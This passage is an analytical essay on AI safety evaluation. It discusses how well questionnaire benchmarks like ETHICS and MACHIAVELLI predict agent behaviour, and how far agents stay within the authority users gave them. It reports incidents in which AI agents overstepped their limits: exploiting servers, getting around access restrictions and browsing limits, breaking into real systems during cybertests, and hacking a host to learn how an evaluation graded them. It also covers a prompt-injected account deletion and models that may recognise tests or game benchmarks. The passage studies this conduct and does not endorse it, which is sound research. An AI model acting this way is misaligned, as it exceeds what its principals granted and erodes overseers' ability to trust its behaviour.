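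### What models answer and what agents do

Even a well-corrected correlation is useful only if the safety test measures how the model behaves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young classify both ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI as questionnaires, because the model reads a short description and answers in text, often by choosing from a list. They compare these benchmarks to personality tests. An extraversion questionnaire is valid only if people who score high behave in a more extraverted way.

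By their account, using a questionnaire to judge an agent requires two assumptions. The first is that the model's answers match what it does inside a scaffold, the software that connects a language model to tools and feeds it information. The second is that its behavior carries over from one real situation to another. A model that behaves well only when it notices it is being tested would violate the second assumption.

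Their example is a model whose developer is about to replace it. A questionnaire tells the model that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. A real agent might learn of its replacement from one email among others about lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office chatter, and nobody would ask it anything. The questionnaire is informative only if the model correctly predicts how it would act in that situation and is inclined to report it.

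This criticism does not affect every use of such tests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that ETHICS can measure how well a model predicts people's moral judgments, so the correlation of 82.2% is still a valid finding about knowledge. MACHIAVELLI is harder to classify. Its developers intended it to measure harmful behavior by agents, and the model makes a series of choices in a game rather than giving an opinion. But the model still picks from written options and can't affect anything outside the story.

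In the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, two models that looked about equally safe in chat differed greatly once they had tools. Questionnaires may therefore not even rank models correctly by how dangerous they are, as they would if every model misbehaved twice as often with tools as its answers suggested. Some chat training does carry over to tools, though, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the question empirically open.

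Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, object to scoring agents by whether they refuse. The harm in an agent's action, they argue, often lies in the relation between the authority the action uses and the authority the user granted. If auth(a) is the set of permissions that action a uses and A is the set the user granted, the agent shows restraint when

auth(a) ⊆ A,

meaning that every permission it uses is one it has. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder. One agent uses a tool that can reach only that folder, and another uses a tool that can reach the whole account. Both finish the job and neither refuses, so they get the same refusal score, although only one stayed within its authority.

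In research they cite, agents used only the minimum necessary authority throughout the task for fewer than 15% of ordinary requests. They also describe a model trained to reject malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. When such an instruction described deleting a user's account as part of a product test, the trained model deleted the account in 78% of attacks, whereas the original model refused. The training had apparently taught the model to look for suspicious wording, which this instruction lacked.

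Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot make agents safe in this sense, because the limits of the user's permission are not in the text the model reads. They recommend that separate software check each action against those limits. Their conclusion about training seems too strong, because developers can write many limits into an agent's instructions, and Plaut's agents learned to ask for missing details and did so on tasks they had not trained on. But their argument is still a reason to treat overstepping as ambiguous evidence, since an agent that exceeds a limit nobody told it about may have the right goal and too little information.

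### Actions on real websites and networks

Incidents avoid some of the weaknesses of questionnaires because the models took real actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

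Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than four earlier ones, in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

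Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. Most incident reports don't allow this calculation, because nobody knows how many opportunities the model had to misbehave. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The difference between three in 141,000 and nine in 43 doesn't show that one set of models was thousands of times safer, because the tasks and models differed and Anthropic's search missed the fourth case.

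More capable models will also tend to produce more incidents even if their aims are the same. Suppose two models each try to get around a restriction in 10% of the tasks that have one. If the weaker model succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the stronger one in 80%, successful workarounds will occur in 2% and 8% of those tasks. A count of incidents would make the stronger model look four times as badly behaved. If robustness had been measured too, it would probably correlate with incidents because of this difference in capability.

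### Four explanations for the same action

When an agent submits a sensitive form on a real website, the log of its actions could be the same under four different explanations. The agent may have learned to value finishing a task over respecting limits, although its training never rewarded this, which would be goal misgeneralization. Its training may instead have rewarded finished tasks regardless of how the agent finished them, which would be a fault in the reward. The instructions may have omitted that the site was live. Or the agent may have lacked the skill to recognize the form as sensitive.

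Bayes' rule shows how little such a log can add. When we compare a wrong goal with a mistaken belief,

new odds = old odds × P(action | wrong goal) / P(action | mistaken belief).

If an agent with the wrong goal and an agent that thought it was in a simulation would each submit the form in 30% of such situations, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and seeing the form submitted does not change the odds between the two explanations. To distinguish them, researchers could repeat the task after telling the agent clearly that the site is real. An agent that was only mistaken should stop, while one that puts completing the task first may look for another way to do it. Researchers would also have to inspect the training rewards to rule out a flaw in them.

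In the four break-ins, the exercise included breaking into a simulated target, so a model with exactly the intended goal might have attacked a real system if it believed the target was simulated, as it had been told. Its behavior after finding evidence that the system was real would be more informative about its goal than the attack itself. In the AISI test, internet access was intentional, so a faulty connection cannot explain what happened, but the model could still have misunderstood the limits of the task.

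Anthropic itself has struggled to settle on an interpretation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the setup error explained the break-ins better than misaligned goals did, and later retreated from this claim. The two explanations could both be true, since a setup error can give a model with a wrong goal the opportunity to act on it. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that models also took advantage of other errors in its test environments, though without compromising any outside system.

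Observers outside the company disagree in similar ways. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, discuss a case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Many AI safety researchers treat such incidents as a crisis for alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a position between that view and the cybersecurity community's. Trying to learn the grading method looks like reward seeking, but whether it was also goal misgeneralization depends on the training reward.

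Improvement over time is also ambiguous. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. Better training may have changed what the models do, or they may have noticed they were being tested. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is similarly hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game benchmarks. Partly because of these doubts, developers combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people search for bad behavior.

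### Low risk because of limited capability

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. They agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

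The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had reached a similar judgment about Claude Opus 4 in 2025, also partly because of that model's limited capabilities.

A judgment of this kind is weak evidence about goals. Roughly,

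P(catastrophe) = P(dangerous goal) × P(able to carry it out | dangerous goal).

As an invented example, if a model has a 10% chance of having a harmful goal and a 1% chance of being able to carry it out, the risk is 0.1%. If the chance of being able to carry it out rises to 50%, the risk rises to 5%, even though the model's goals haven't changed. That ability depends partly on skills that hold up in unfamiliar situations, so a gain in robustness could undermine the case for a model's safety when that case rests on the model's inability to carry out a harmful goal.

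Limited capability may soon no longer be a good reason to consider risk low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from models speeding up AI research was also low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims in its case on misalignment, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. None of the eight is about robustness to distribution shift. The claim closest to goal misgeneralization is that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts should cause little harm. Anthropic lists as limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find than it expects, that models may recognize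 tests more often than it believes, and that their tendencies could change suddenly as they grow.
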